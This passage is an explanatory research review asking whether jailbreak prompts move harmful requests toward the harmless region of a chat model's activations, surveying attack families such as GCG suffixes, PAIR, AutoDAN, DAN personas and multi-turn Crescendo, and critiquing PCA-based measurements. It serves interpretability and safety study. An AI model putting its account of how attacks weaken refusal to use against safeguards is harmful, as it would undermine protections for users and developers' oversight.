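# Do jailbreak prompts move harmful requests into the harmless region of a language model's activation space?

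## What does it mean for a jailbreak prompt to look harmless inside a model?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that continues text, that its developer has trained further to answer users' messages. This training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a crime, while still answering harmless ones. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has reworded, extended or wrapped in other text to try to get a chat model to answer it. The jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer that addresses the request, and fails if the model refuses or replies with something irrelevant. A jailbreak's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds.

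One explanation for why some jailbreak prompts succeed and others fail comes from examining the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. In many models, the numbers for plain harmful requests lie in one region and those for harmless requests lie in another. Based on this separation, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* that successful jailbreak prompts move a harmful request toward the harmless region.

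### Refusal and the attacks on it

Refusal training is only one of the safeguards around a commercial model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also lists software that screens users' prompts and the model's replies, and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes a model's safety training from classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. The hypothesis concerns only the model's own refusals, so a prompt could shift the model's internal state as predicted and still be blocked by a filter outside the model.

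These safeguards vary a good deal in strength. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though for some models the search took experts much longer than before. In a July 2026 test, FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Outsiders cannot read the internal state of these commercial systems, so studies of the shift rely on models whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the systems FAR.AI tested.

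There is no settled classification of jailbreaks. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 methods into six classes and files GCG and PAIR together as feedback-based, while He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, use five types and put those two methods in different ones. The families that matter for the measurements are these:

- Optimised suffixes: GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and tunes it by automatic search. The string usually reads as gibberish.
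- Automatic rewriting: in PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites the request while another evaluates the attempts.
- Evolved templates: AutoDAN applies a genetic algorithm, a procedure of variation and selection, to whole prompts and keeps them fluent.
- Personas: DAN ("Do Anything Now") and its relatives are handwritten prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules.
- Persuasion: the attacker rephrases the request using techniques that work on people.
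- Code disguise: CodeChameleon recasts the request as a code-completion task.
- Multi-turn conversation: Crescendo, as Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it, starts from ordinary questions and approaches the harmful one over several exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, study its effect on a model's internal state.

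These jailbreak prompts have little in common on the surface. A GCG suffix leaves the wording of the original request intact, while a persuasive paraphrase may replace all of it. An internal explanation is appealing largely because it could cover all of these prompts if they produced the same change inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each token's vector:

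$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The attention term brings in information from that token and the tokens before it, and the MLP term (a small neural network within the layer) transforms the information already in the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

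Attention doesn't extend to later words, so the activation of each word in a request can carry information only about that word and the ones before it. Only the last word's activation can carry information about the whole request, so researchers who want a single vector to represent a whole prompt usually take it from near the end.

But a chat model's input has two positions that could count as its end. Before the user's text reaches the model, software places it in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text. The last template token comes after the markers that close the user's turn, immediately before the answer. At both positions, the model has access to the entire request.

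The closing markers seem to make a large difference to whether a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, with and without these markers. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model may not form its refusal signal until it processes the markers. But the drop could also occur because a prompt without its markers is an unfamiliar kind of input, and earlier work had already shown that changes to the template can weaken refusal. The models still refused most of these requests without the markers, so the user's text alone supplies a good part of what leads to refusal.

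### Concepts as directions

A common hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction means more of the concept and moving it the opposite way means less. No single number in an activation stands for "harmful". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) lists truth, humour, sentiment and topic among the concepts for which researchers have reported such directions.

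The usual way to find one is simple. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation of each at the same layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves their average difference. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. The result includes accidental differences as well as intended ones, so if the harmful prompts happened to be longer, $r$ would partly encode length. Lin and colleagues therefore stress that the two sets should match in query format and text length and differ only in harmfulness.

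The plain prompts used to compute the two averages are the anchor prompts, and the line from the harmful average to the harmless one is the harmful–harmless axis. A researcher can place any other prompt on this axis by computing how far along it the prompt's activation falls. A jailbreak prompt "looks harmless" inside a model if its activation lies near those of plain harmless requests along this axis. Zhao and colleagues use a model's "belief" of harmfulness to mean a score that compares an activation with the two averages.

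A direction might separate two groups of prompts without affecting how the model responds to them. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs and observing the output. Arditi and colleagues steered chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

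So the direction has a causal role, but we can't tell from the yoga answer what that role is. Adding the vector may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, which then led it to refuse. Or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then gave the sort of reason that refusals usually contain. Every measurement of a jailbreak prompt along this direction is ambiguous in the same way.

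### The hypothesis, taken apart

The hypothesis runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. A successful jailbreak prompt shifts the request toward the harmless prompts, compared with the same request asked plainly.
2. A failed jailbreak prompt shifts it less.
3. The shift is why the model complies.

Claim 1 is weak by itself. Adding a few hundred words to a short request will change its activation, and some of that change may well fall along the axis. The claim would also hold for a request that moves a long way toward the harmless group but stops well short of it.

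Claim 2 adds a comparison between successful and failed jailbreak prompts. If both come from the same attack, they share much of its form, so a difference in their activations is harder to attribute to the wrapping. But the comparison depends on what counts as failure. Lin and colleagues count irrelevant answers as failures, and they describe a suffix that in effect cancels the request and asks for a joke instead. Such a prompt is harmless, so its activation may belong with those of harmless prompts even though the jailbreak failed. Claim 2 can therefore hold only as a tendency, and a very large shift may mean that the prompt no longer makes the harmful request.

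Evidence for claims 1 and 2, however strong, can't establish claim 3. To test it, researchers have to intervene. They can move the activation without using an ordinary jailbreak, or run the jailbreak while blocking the movement, and then check whether the model's answer changes. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) make this point in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* about their own measurements, which they call correlational.

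### Rival readings of a shift

If a successful jailbreak prompt lands nearer the harmless prompts, the most literal interpretation is that the model represents the request as harmless. The model can still refuse, but the prompt doesn't trigger a refusal. From their results, He and colleagues conclude that jailbreak prompts distort the model's internal representation of harmfulness, so that it treats malicious instructions as safe. Ball and colleagues tested the same idea and found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models they examined. This interpretation fits persuasion prompts especially well, because a persuasive paraphrase changes what the request appears to be about. Zhao and colleagues found some persuasion prompts that scored as harmless at the last instruction token.

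Another reading is that the model still represents the request as harmful, but the signal leading from that representation to a refusal is weaker. Zhao and colleagues argue this for some other jailbreaks. They compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases.

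Ball and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how far a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal and how often it worked. One persona prompt succeeded on 96.88% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B although it lowered the signal comparatively little. They offer two explanations, both from earlier work by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. The model's training to follow instructions may outweigh its training to refuse ("competing objectives"), or the prompt may be of a kind that the model recognises as harmful but does not refuse ("mismatched generalization").

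The shift may just be a by-product of the wrapper's length and form, since anchor prompts are mostly short, plain questions and many jailbreak prompts are long and oddly formatted. When Ball and colleagues plotted how each jailbreak changes a request's activation, the changes grouped by type of jailbreak, so much of the change depends on the wrapper. Their plot does not show how much of this wrapper-dependent change lies along the harmful–harmless axis.

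*LatentBreak* (2025) introduces an attack that substitutes individual words and barely lengthens the prompt. In its plots for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and another established attack formed tight clusters nearer the harmless prompts, while successful prompts from the word-substitution attack hardly moved. The paper suggests that prompt length may play a central role in the difference, and calls the analysis preliminary and qualitative. The plots are two-dimensional, so they could miss movement in other directions. If the observation holds up, it would also count against claim 3, since the word-substitution prompts succeeded with little visible shift. One control would be to put a harmless request in the same wrapper as a harmful one. If it moves as far along the axis as the harmful request does, harmfulness has little to do with the movement.

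Finally, the shift may reflect a decision the model has already made. At the last template token, the model is about to produce the first word of its response, and the activation there carries information about what that response will be. A jailbroken request and a harmless request would then resemble each other because the model is about to comply with both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the resemblance in earlier studies "may simply stem from both being accepted by the model". This is a serious problem for measurements at that position, because every successful jailbreak would show the shift there, whatever made it succeed, and claims 1 and 2 would be true almost by construction.

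## How are prompts placed on a harmful–harmless axis?

The usual method for drawing these maps comes from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which studied safety prompts, the instructions to behave responsibly that developers place before a user's message. Lin and colleagues then reused that study's prompts and most of its method to study jailbreaks. The method first fits a two-dimensional map using only plain harmful and harmless requests, then places jailbreak prompts on it. Several choices in this process can change what the map appears to show.

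### Choosing the anchor prompts

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick a verb and write two "How to" questions with it, one harmful and one harmless. For "capture", one question is about kidnapping someone and the other about photographing a family trip. They dropped pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the supposedly harmless question, and checked the rest by hand. One rejected question asked how to smuggle documents past a security checkpoint. They then sampled 100 questions of each kind with similar lengths, averaging 14.0 tokens for the harmful ones and 13.8 for the harmless ones.

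Since the two sets share their verbs, format and length, harmfulness should be the main difference between them. AdvBench, by contrast, consists of commands, so pairing it with harmless questions would make the axis partly separate commands from questions. Zheng and colleagues tried this mismatch while using their map to tune safety prompts automatically. With either set of anchors, the eight models complied with 1.6% of harmful requests on average under the tuned prompts. But their average score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, was 59.0% with the mismatched anchors and 63.5% with the matched ones. Zheng and colleagues think the difference in format probably interfered with the method. This is indirect evidence about the axis, since it comes from the tuned prompts.

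Jailbreak prompts can differ in form from both anchor sets even when the two sets match each other. Lin and colleagues built their jailbreaks from AdvBench commands, so even their unmodified requests differ in form from both sets.

Other studies build their pairs by rewriting harmful questions as harmless ones. Ball et al. had ChatGPT do this while keeping most of each question's words. He et al. had GPT-4 change the meaning, so that a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. An axis built from such pairs may partly reflect differences in vocabulary, such as "steal" versus "protect".

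The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for seven families of jailbreak prompts and four sets of benign prompts, including XSTest, which contains harmless requests on sensitive topics. Some jailbreak families overlapped with the benign prompts, including those from XSTest. If a map's harmless prompts all cover everyday topics such as family trips and recycling, it can't distinguish a jailbreak prompt that the model represents as innocuous from one it represents as sensitive but acceptable.

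### Recording an activation

For each prompt, the researcher records the activation at one layer and one token, but there is no standard choice of either. The last token at the last layer remains common, and *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) uses it to map 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts. *ReGA* (2025), which builds a safety filter from activations, uses the middle layer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel and colleagues use activations from the model's response instead of the prompt.

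| Study | Token | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Last token of the input | Last |
| Lin and colleagues | Last token of the input | Last |
| Ball and colleagues | End of the instruction | Middle (16 or 20, by model size) |
| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Each layer in turn |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Every token of the response | Last for Llama 3 8B, 20 for a hardened version |

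Zheng and colleagues chose the last layer because they expected its activation to combine how the model interprets the query with how it will respond. The model also computes its next-token probabilities from this activation by a linear map, which suits a linear method such as PCA. But an activation so close to the output may reflect the coming reply more than the request. Ball and colleagues chose middle layers, which earlier work had associated with high-level meaning.

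He et al. found that a jailbreak prompt can look harmless at one layer and harmful at another. At each layer they trained probes, simple classifiers that learn to label an activation as safe or harmful. On Llama 2 7B, the probes approached 99% accuracy on plain prompts from about the tenth layer. Before that layer, they labelled most jailbreak prompts safe, including PAIR prompts. In the last ten or so layers, they still labelled CodeChameleon prompts safe but tended to label AutoDAN and PAIR prompts harmful.

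He et al. count the probes' "safe" labels in early layers as evidence that jailbreaks deceive the model. But the probes were also less accurate on plain prompts in those layers, so a "safe" label there may only mean that the model had not yet computed much about harm.

The choice of token is harder to compare across studies, partly because the names for token positions are unreliable. Ball and colleagues call their position the last instruction token, but they also say it corresponds to the "end of instruction" tag, which belongs to the chat template. When they built a second harmfulness direction from the average over all tokens, they still found that jailbreaks lowered the signal, though by less in every model except MPT 7B.

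### Fitting the plane

An activation in Llama 3 8B contains 4,096 numbers, far too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the anchor activations and $a$ their average. PCA starts from their covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-a)(h_i-a)^\top$$

The first principal component $v_1$ is the unit vector along which the anchors have the greatest variance, $v_1^\top C v_1$. The second, $v_2$, has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to $v_1$. With these two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the position of any activation $h$ on the map is

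$$g(h) = V^\top(h-a)$$

PCA ignores the labels and finds the directions along which the anchors vary most. Harmfulness therefore dominates the first component only if it spreads the anchors out more than any other difference does, which is the practical reason for matching the anchors so carefully.

Lin and colleagues fit the plane to the anchors alone and then apply the same $g$ to the jailbreak prompts. If the fit included the jailbreak prompts, the components might mostly describe the length and format of the wrappers.

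Zheng and colleagues fitted their plane to eight groups of prompts: harmful and harmless questions alone, and the same questions with each of three safety prompts. For Llama 2 7B, the second component accounted for 18.2% of the variance, compared with 4.0% in Lin and colleagues' fit to the anchors alone. The safety prompts probably explain most of the difference. That suited Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to see the effect of safety prompts, but including jailbreak prompts in the fit would make the axis harder to interpret.

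### Reading off a position

The next step is to average the map positions of the harmful anchors, which gives the harmful centre $c_r$, and those of the harmless anchors, which gives the harmless centre $c_a$. (The subscripts stand for "refusal" and "acceptance".) The unit vector from one to the other is what Lin and colleagues call the acceptance direction:

$$e_a = \frac{c_a-c_r}{\lVert c_a-c_r\rVert}$$

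A prompt's position along the axis, as a fraction of the distance between the centres, is then

$$s(h) = \frac{(g(h)-c_r)^\top e_a}{\lVert c_a-c_r\rVert}$$

The harmful centre is at 0 and the harmless centre is at 1. A prompt can fall below 0 or above 1. The shift that a jailbreak causes is the jailbreak prompt's position minus the plain request's position.

Lin and colleagues report raw distances along the axis, not fractions of the gap between the two centres, so their distances can't be compared between models. Adding a group's distances to the two centres gives the gap, which is about 90 units for Llama 2 7B and 34 for Vicuna 7B. A shift of 20 units would cover less than a quarter of the gap in Llama 2 and more than half of it in Vicuna.

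Fractions solve this problem but don't account for how widely each group is scattered. The gap between Gemma 7B's harmful and harmless anchors is about 79 units, slightly larger than Llama 3 8B's 75, yet Gemma's anchors overlap much more. A position 60% of the way between the groups therefore means something different when they overlap than when they are tightly clustered.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harmful centre is at (0, 0), the harmless centre is at (10, 0), and a jailbreak prompt lands at (6, 8). The axis runs horizontally from the harmful centre to the harmless one, so the prompt is 60% of the way along it. But the prompt is also 8 units off the axis, which puts it $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$ units from the harmful centre and $\sqrt{4^2+8^2}\approx 8.9$ units from the harmless centre. The two centres are 10 units apart, so the prompt is nearly as far from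 the harmless centre as the harmful centre is.

Suppose the map leaves out a third coordinate, on which both centres are at 0 and the jailbreak prompt is at 20. If the plain request was exactly at the harmful centre, the jailbreak moved it from (0, 0, 0) to (6, 8, 20).

| | Flat map | With the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the axis | 60% | 60% |
| Distance to the harmless centre | 8.9 | 21.9 |
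| Distance to the harmful centre | 10 | 22.4 |
| Share of the squared movement that lies along the axis | 36% | 7.2% |

The position is the same in both columns, but "it moved toward the harmless prompts" describes the second much less accurately, because most of the movement there was in a different direction.

The prompt is still slightly closer to the harmless centre, and this would be true whatever the third coordinate was. If $D$ is the gap between the centres and $p$ is the prompt's distance along the axis from the harmful one, then

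$$d_{\text{harmful}}^2 - d_{\text{harmless}}^2 = 2Dp - D^2$$

Here that equals 20, with or without the third coordinate, because any displacement at right angles to the axis adds the same amount to both squared distances. A prompt is closer to the harmless centre whenever it is more than halfway along the axis towards it, even if it is far from both groups.

### What the flat map leaves out

A rough test of a map is how much of the anchors' variance it retains. Lin and colleagues' map of Llama 2 7B retains about 50%, with 46.4% on the first component and 4.0% on the second. About 86% of the retained variance is the difference between the harmful and harmless groups. This difference therefore makes up at least 43% of all the variance among the Llama 2 anchors, so the map shows the main thing that distinguishes them. For Gemma 7B, the difference makes up only 8% of the variance.

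A two-dimensional map that retains less of the variance can still separate harmful from harmless prompts. Across the eight models that Zheng and colleagues examined, the first two components retained between 23% (CodeLlama) and 55% (Llama 2) of the variance, and the harmful and harmless questions were largely separable in all eight. The third to sixth components separated them poorly, so much of the lost variance presumably had little to do with harm.

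Bullwinkel and colleagues' map of Llama 3 8B retained only 6.7%, and the two groups barely separated on it. But a small neural network they trained on all 4,096 numbers classified 99.7% of the test tokens correctly, so the activations did distinguish the groups and the flat map had lost most of the distinction. The 99.7% may be somewhat inflated, because the data appear to have been split randomly by token, which could put tokens from the same response in both the training and the test data.

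The two studies applied PCA to different kinds of data, so the 50% and 6.7% figures don't show that Llama 2 represents harm more clearly than Llama 3. Lin and colleagues plotted one point for each short, carefully matched question. Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted one for every token of every response. Tokens differ in meaning, grammar and position as well as in whether the response is harmful, so this second dataset contained far more variation unrelated to harm.

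There is also a limit to what the retained share can tell us about jailbreaks, since it describes the anchors. A map could retain 90% of the anchors' variance and still miss most of what a jailbreak does. Zheng and colleagues give a formula that separates the two parts of a movement. If $\Delta h$ is the change in an activation and the columns of $U$ are directions that complete $V$ to a full set of axes, all at right angles to one another, then

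$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2 = \lVert V^\top\Delta h\rVert^2 + \lVert U^\top\Delta h\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared movement that the map shows, and the second is the squared movement it leaves out. In the worked example they are 100 and 400, so the map shows 20% of the total. This percentage would be easy to publish next to every map of jailbreak prompts, and it would be more informative than the variance of the anchors.

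In a related check, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase successful jailbreak prompts, which stopped nearly all of them from working. They then measured how clearly the paraphrased prompts separated from the originals, both inside the plane and outside it. For prompts from a variant of GCG, the difference between originals and paraphrases accounted for 54% of the variance inside the plane and 12% outside. For a variant of AutoDAN, it accounted for 4% inside and 13% outside. Lin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing mainly changes the harmfulness shown in the plane. The GCG figures support this, but the AutoDAN figures, which come from only about a dozen prompts, suggest that a jailbreak can stop working without moving much in the plane.

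Adding a third dimension to the plots helps only a little. Dang and colleagues plotted three components and found that the jailbreak families occupied different regions, but they caution that one can't tell from the plots whether the original space contains a shared safety direction.

### Other measures

The simplest alternative is to project each activation onto the difference of means in the full space instead of using a plane. The two methods are closely related, because the line between the centres on the map is the part of that difference that lies in the plane, while the full-space method also keeps the rest. But it gives only one number per prompt, which doesn't show movement away from the axis unless the researcher also reports the distance from it.

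Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores overall length:

$$\cos(h,r) = \frac{h^\top r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Ball and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare each token's activation with a harmfulness direction $r$, which points from harmless to harmful. This lets them follow the signal through a prompt and into the response. But the cosine can fall even if the component along $r$ stays the same. For example, an activation of length 10 with a component of 6 along $r$ has a cosine of 0.6. If a jailbreak wrapper adds 20 units at right angles to both the activation and $r$, the length grows to 22.4 and the cosine drops to 0.27, although the component along $r$ is still 6. A lower cosine therefore shows that harmfulness is a smaller part of the activation, but not necessarily that the model represents less of it. Reporting the projection onto $r$ as well would distinguish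 the two cases.

Another score, of the kind that Zhao and colleagues use, subtracts the cosine similarity to one group's average from the cosine similarity to the other's:

$$\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer in direction to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The size of the score is harder to interpret. If the harmful average is at (100, 0) and the harmless average is at (100, 10), a prompt at (100, 6) is again 60% of the way from harmful to harmless, but its score is only about −0.001 because all three vectors point in almost the same direction. These scores are useful for comparing prompts within one model, layer and token position, but much less useful for comparisons across them.

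Probes turn a position into a label. He and colleagues use three kinds:

- The linear probe learns whatever weighted sum of the activation's numbers best separates the two groups.
- The centroid probe, which they call a cluster probe, picks the group whose average is closer.
- The PCA probe projects the activation onto the leading component and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' medians.

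The distance formula above shows that the centroid probe is equivalent to a cut halfway along the full-space axis. It would label the prompt in the worked example safe, although that prompt is more than twice as far from either centre as the centres are from each other. A probe that is highly accurate on plain prompts may also be unreliable on jailbreak prompts, which can be quite unlike its training prompts.

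He and colleagues also converted the probes' directions into words, using the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. The centroid and PCA directions gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. The linear probe was slightly more accurate than the other two, but most of its words made no sense. He and colleagues take the words from the centroid and PCA probes as strong evidence that the directions represent safety. But models begin answers with "Sure" and refusals with "cannot", so the words fit at least as well with directions that represent whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

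To plot jailbreak types, Ball and colleagues subtract the activation of the plain request from that of its jailbreak version and apply PCA to the differences. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the request. But the plot includes no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether jailbreaks move requests toward the harmless region. Two jailbreaks that are close together in the plot may both move requests toward the harmless prompts, or both move them away.

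Finally, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws a map meant to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. The map can suggest whether jailbreak prompts mix with harmless ones or form a separate cluster. It doesn't preserve distances between groups, so a jailbreak cluster drawn midway between the harmful and harmless clusters may be far from the midpoint in the model's activation space. The standard version also has no equivalent of $g$ for adding a new prompt to an existing map, so the researcher has to redraw the whole map, and the anchors may move.

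## What did the first comparison of successful and failed jailbreaks find?

In November 2024, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Lin and colleagues claimed that successful jailbreaks move a request further toward the harmless prompts than failed ones do. They based this on maps of the kind described above and a table of average distances. They then tested whether pushing prompts along the axis makes attacks more effective, which is a separate question from whether the pattern exists.

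### What they compared

Lin and colleagues used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions from Zheng and colleagues as anchors, and the first 100 entries of AdvBench as the requests to jailbreak. They applied GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to each request on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and added Vicuna 7B in an appendix. Each combination of model and attack gives 100 jailbreak prompts to divide into successes and failures.

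For GCG and AutoDAN, an answer counted as a success only if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases and a classifier (a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned for the job) classified it as carrying out the harmful request. PAIR used Mixtral 8x7B both to write its attempts and to judge them, so its successes may reflect a somewhat different standard.

Lin and colleagues give each group's average distance to the harmful and harmless centres. The positions here are calculated from those distances, as percentages of the way from the harmful centre to the harmless one. For example, successful GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B are on average 45.0 units from the harmful centre and 45.5 from the harmless one, so their position is 45.0/(45.0 + 45.5), or about 50%.

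Each attack's column in the table below gives the average position of the failed prompts, then that of the successful ones, with the number of successes out of 100 in brackets.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20%, 50% (40) | 17%, 49% (11) | 59%, 68% (6) |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17%, 53% (18) | 35%, 51% (5) | 55%, 59% (6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45%, 48% (60) | 41%, 53% (1) | 61%, 64% (12) |
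| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49%, 52% (60) | 23%, 45% (54) | 57%, 55% (36) |
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | −14%, 8% (99) | no failures, 47% (100) | 54%, 50% (54) |

On the three Llama models, successful prompts moved requests further toward the harmless centre than failed ones did in all nine comparisons. The same was true on Gemma for GCG and AutoDAN, but for PAIR the failed prompts moved requests further. Vicuna is a much bigger exception, since all three attacks moved requests away from the harmless centre on average.

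Failed jailbreaks also moved far toward the harmless prompts. On Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR prompts were on average 52 percentage points further along than the plain requests, while successful GCG prompts were only 44 points further along. Jailbreak prompts commonly move this way whether or not they succeed, at least on the four main models, so the claim about success depends on how much further the successful ones move than the failed ones.

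Even with that extra distance, successful GCG prompts average only about halfway between the centres on all three Llama models. That average could come from prompts that all lie near the midpoint, or from a mixture of some that barely moved and some that landed among the harmless prompts. The plots show each group's spread as ellipses, but the distance table has only the averages.

### No common threshold

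On Llama 2 7B, the group averages rule out a single threshold along the axis that separates failed from successful prompts for every attack. We might expect such a threshold if moving far enough along the axis were what made a jailbreak succeed. A cutoff at 35% would separate the average failed GCG prompt from the average successful one, but it would put the average failed PAIR prompt among the successes. Raising the cutoff to 63% would correct this for PAIR, but it would put the average successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts among the failures.

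On all four main models, failed PAIR prompts average further along than successful prompts from either of the other attacks. Combining the attacks can therefore hide the difference between successes and failures. On Llama 3 8B, successful prompts are further along than failed ones within each attack, but when the attacks are combined, weighting each group by its number of prompts, failures average 49% and successes 50%. This is because most of the successes come from GCG, whose prompts don't move as far as PAIR's.

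This may be partly because PAIR's rewriting can make a request milder or change its subject. Irrelevant answers count as failures, so some of the failed PAIR prompts may be far along the axis because they no longer ask for anything very harmful. Lin and colleagues don't separate refusals from irrelevant answers in the distance table. A common threshold would look more plausible if the refused PAIR prompts alone fell well short of the successful GCG prompts.

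Their later experiment also produced prompts that moved far along the axis but failed. When they optimised GCG suffixes for this movement on Llama 2 7B, even the failed attacks averaged 64%, compared with 50% for successful ordinary GCG attacks.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) provides related evidence that doesn't depend on a single axis. It trained probes on nine attacks at a time to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a tenth. Accuracy on the unseen attack was often below the random-guessing baseline, and the mean was typically under 70%. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. If a single threshold along one direction had separated success from failure for every attack, a probe could have learned it from nine attacks and applied it to the tenth. The poor transfer doesn't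 prove that no such threshold exists, because a probe can also learn features peculiar to its training attacks.

Success on one model was also a poor predictor of success on another. Of the 100 GCG prompts that Lin and colleagues made for Llama 2 7B, 40 worked on that model, 8 on Vicuna, 2 on Llama 3 8B and none on Llama 2 13B. They conjecture that models represent harmfulness differently. One could check this by placing the same prompts on each model's axis. If they are right, a prompt that works only on Llama 2 7B should usually move much further on that model's axis than on the others.

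### How strong is the evidence?

The number of successes ranges from 1 for AutoDAN on Llama 3 8B to 60 for GCG on the same model. AutoDAN's 53% on Llama 3 8B is therefore the position of a single prompt. PAIR's averages on the two Llama 2 models come from six successes each.

Lin and colleagues report no significance tests, and the spread within each group of jailbreak prompts would be needed to run one. But we can work out how small the spread would have to be for a difference to stand out from chance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of positions within each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

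$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{failed}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{successful}}}}$$

The usual rough standard is a difference of at least two standard errors. GCG on Llama 2 7B, with 60 failures, 40 successes and a difference of 30 points, meets it if $\sigma$ is below about 73 points, and a larger spread would be surprising. GCG on Llama 3 8B also has 100 prompts but a difference of only 3 points, so $\sigma$ would have to be below about 7.5. For PAIR on Llama 2 7B, which has only six successes, the limit is about 11.

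The variance figures for Llama 2 7B imply that the anchors' standard deviation along the axis is at most 14% of the gap. The anchors are short questions that share one format, so jailbreak prompts could well vary more. If they do, chance alone could produce the PAIR difference on Llama 2 7B, and perhaps the GCG difference on Llama 3 8B.

By this rough standard, the differences look reliable for GCG on both Llama 2 models and for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the supposed exception. The PAIR differences on every model, including Gemma's 2.5-point reversal, and the GCG differences on Llama 3 8B and Gemma are small enough that they might disappear or reverse with another hundred requests.

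All nine Llama comparisons agree, which is some evidence even where the individual differences are small. This evidence is weaker than nine independent results would be, because the comparisons use the same 100 requests and closely related models.

The successful and failed groups also contain different requests, a problem that more prompts wouldn't fix. The requests on which GCG succeeded may already have been nearer the harmless centre when asked plainly, either because they were milder or because of how AdvBench phrased them. The final positions would then differ even if the attack had moved every request by the same amount. Subtracting each request's starting position would remove this problem, but Lin and colleagues report only the average starting position of all 100 requests. Different starting positions could easily explain a 3-point difference, but are unlikely to explain the whole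 30-point difference for GCG on Llama 2 7B.

### The effect of early stopping

In the main comparison, Lin and colleagues stopped each GCG and AutoDAN search as soon as a prompt succeeded, but ran unsuccessful searches to the last step. The table therefore compares successful prompts from the step where they first worked with failed prompts from the end of a full search.

Lin and colleagues reran GCG and AutoDAN without early stopping, scoring only the final prompt of each search, and they report that their conclusion still holds. They kept the original results for PAIR, which stops on success by design. In the new runs, AutoDAN had no successes on the three Llama models, so GCG is the only check on those models. The GCG positions are again given for failed prompts, then successful ones, with the number of successes in brackets.

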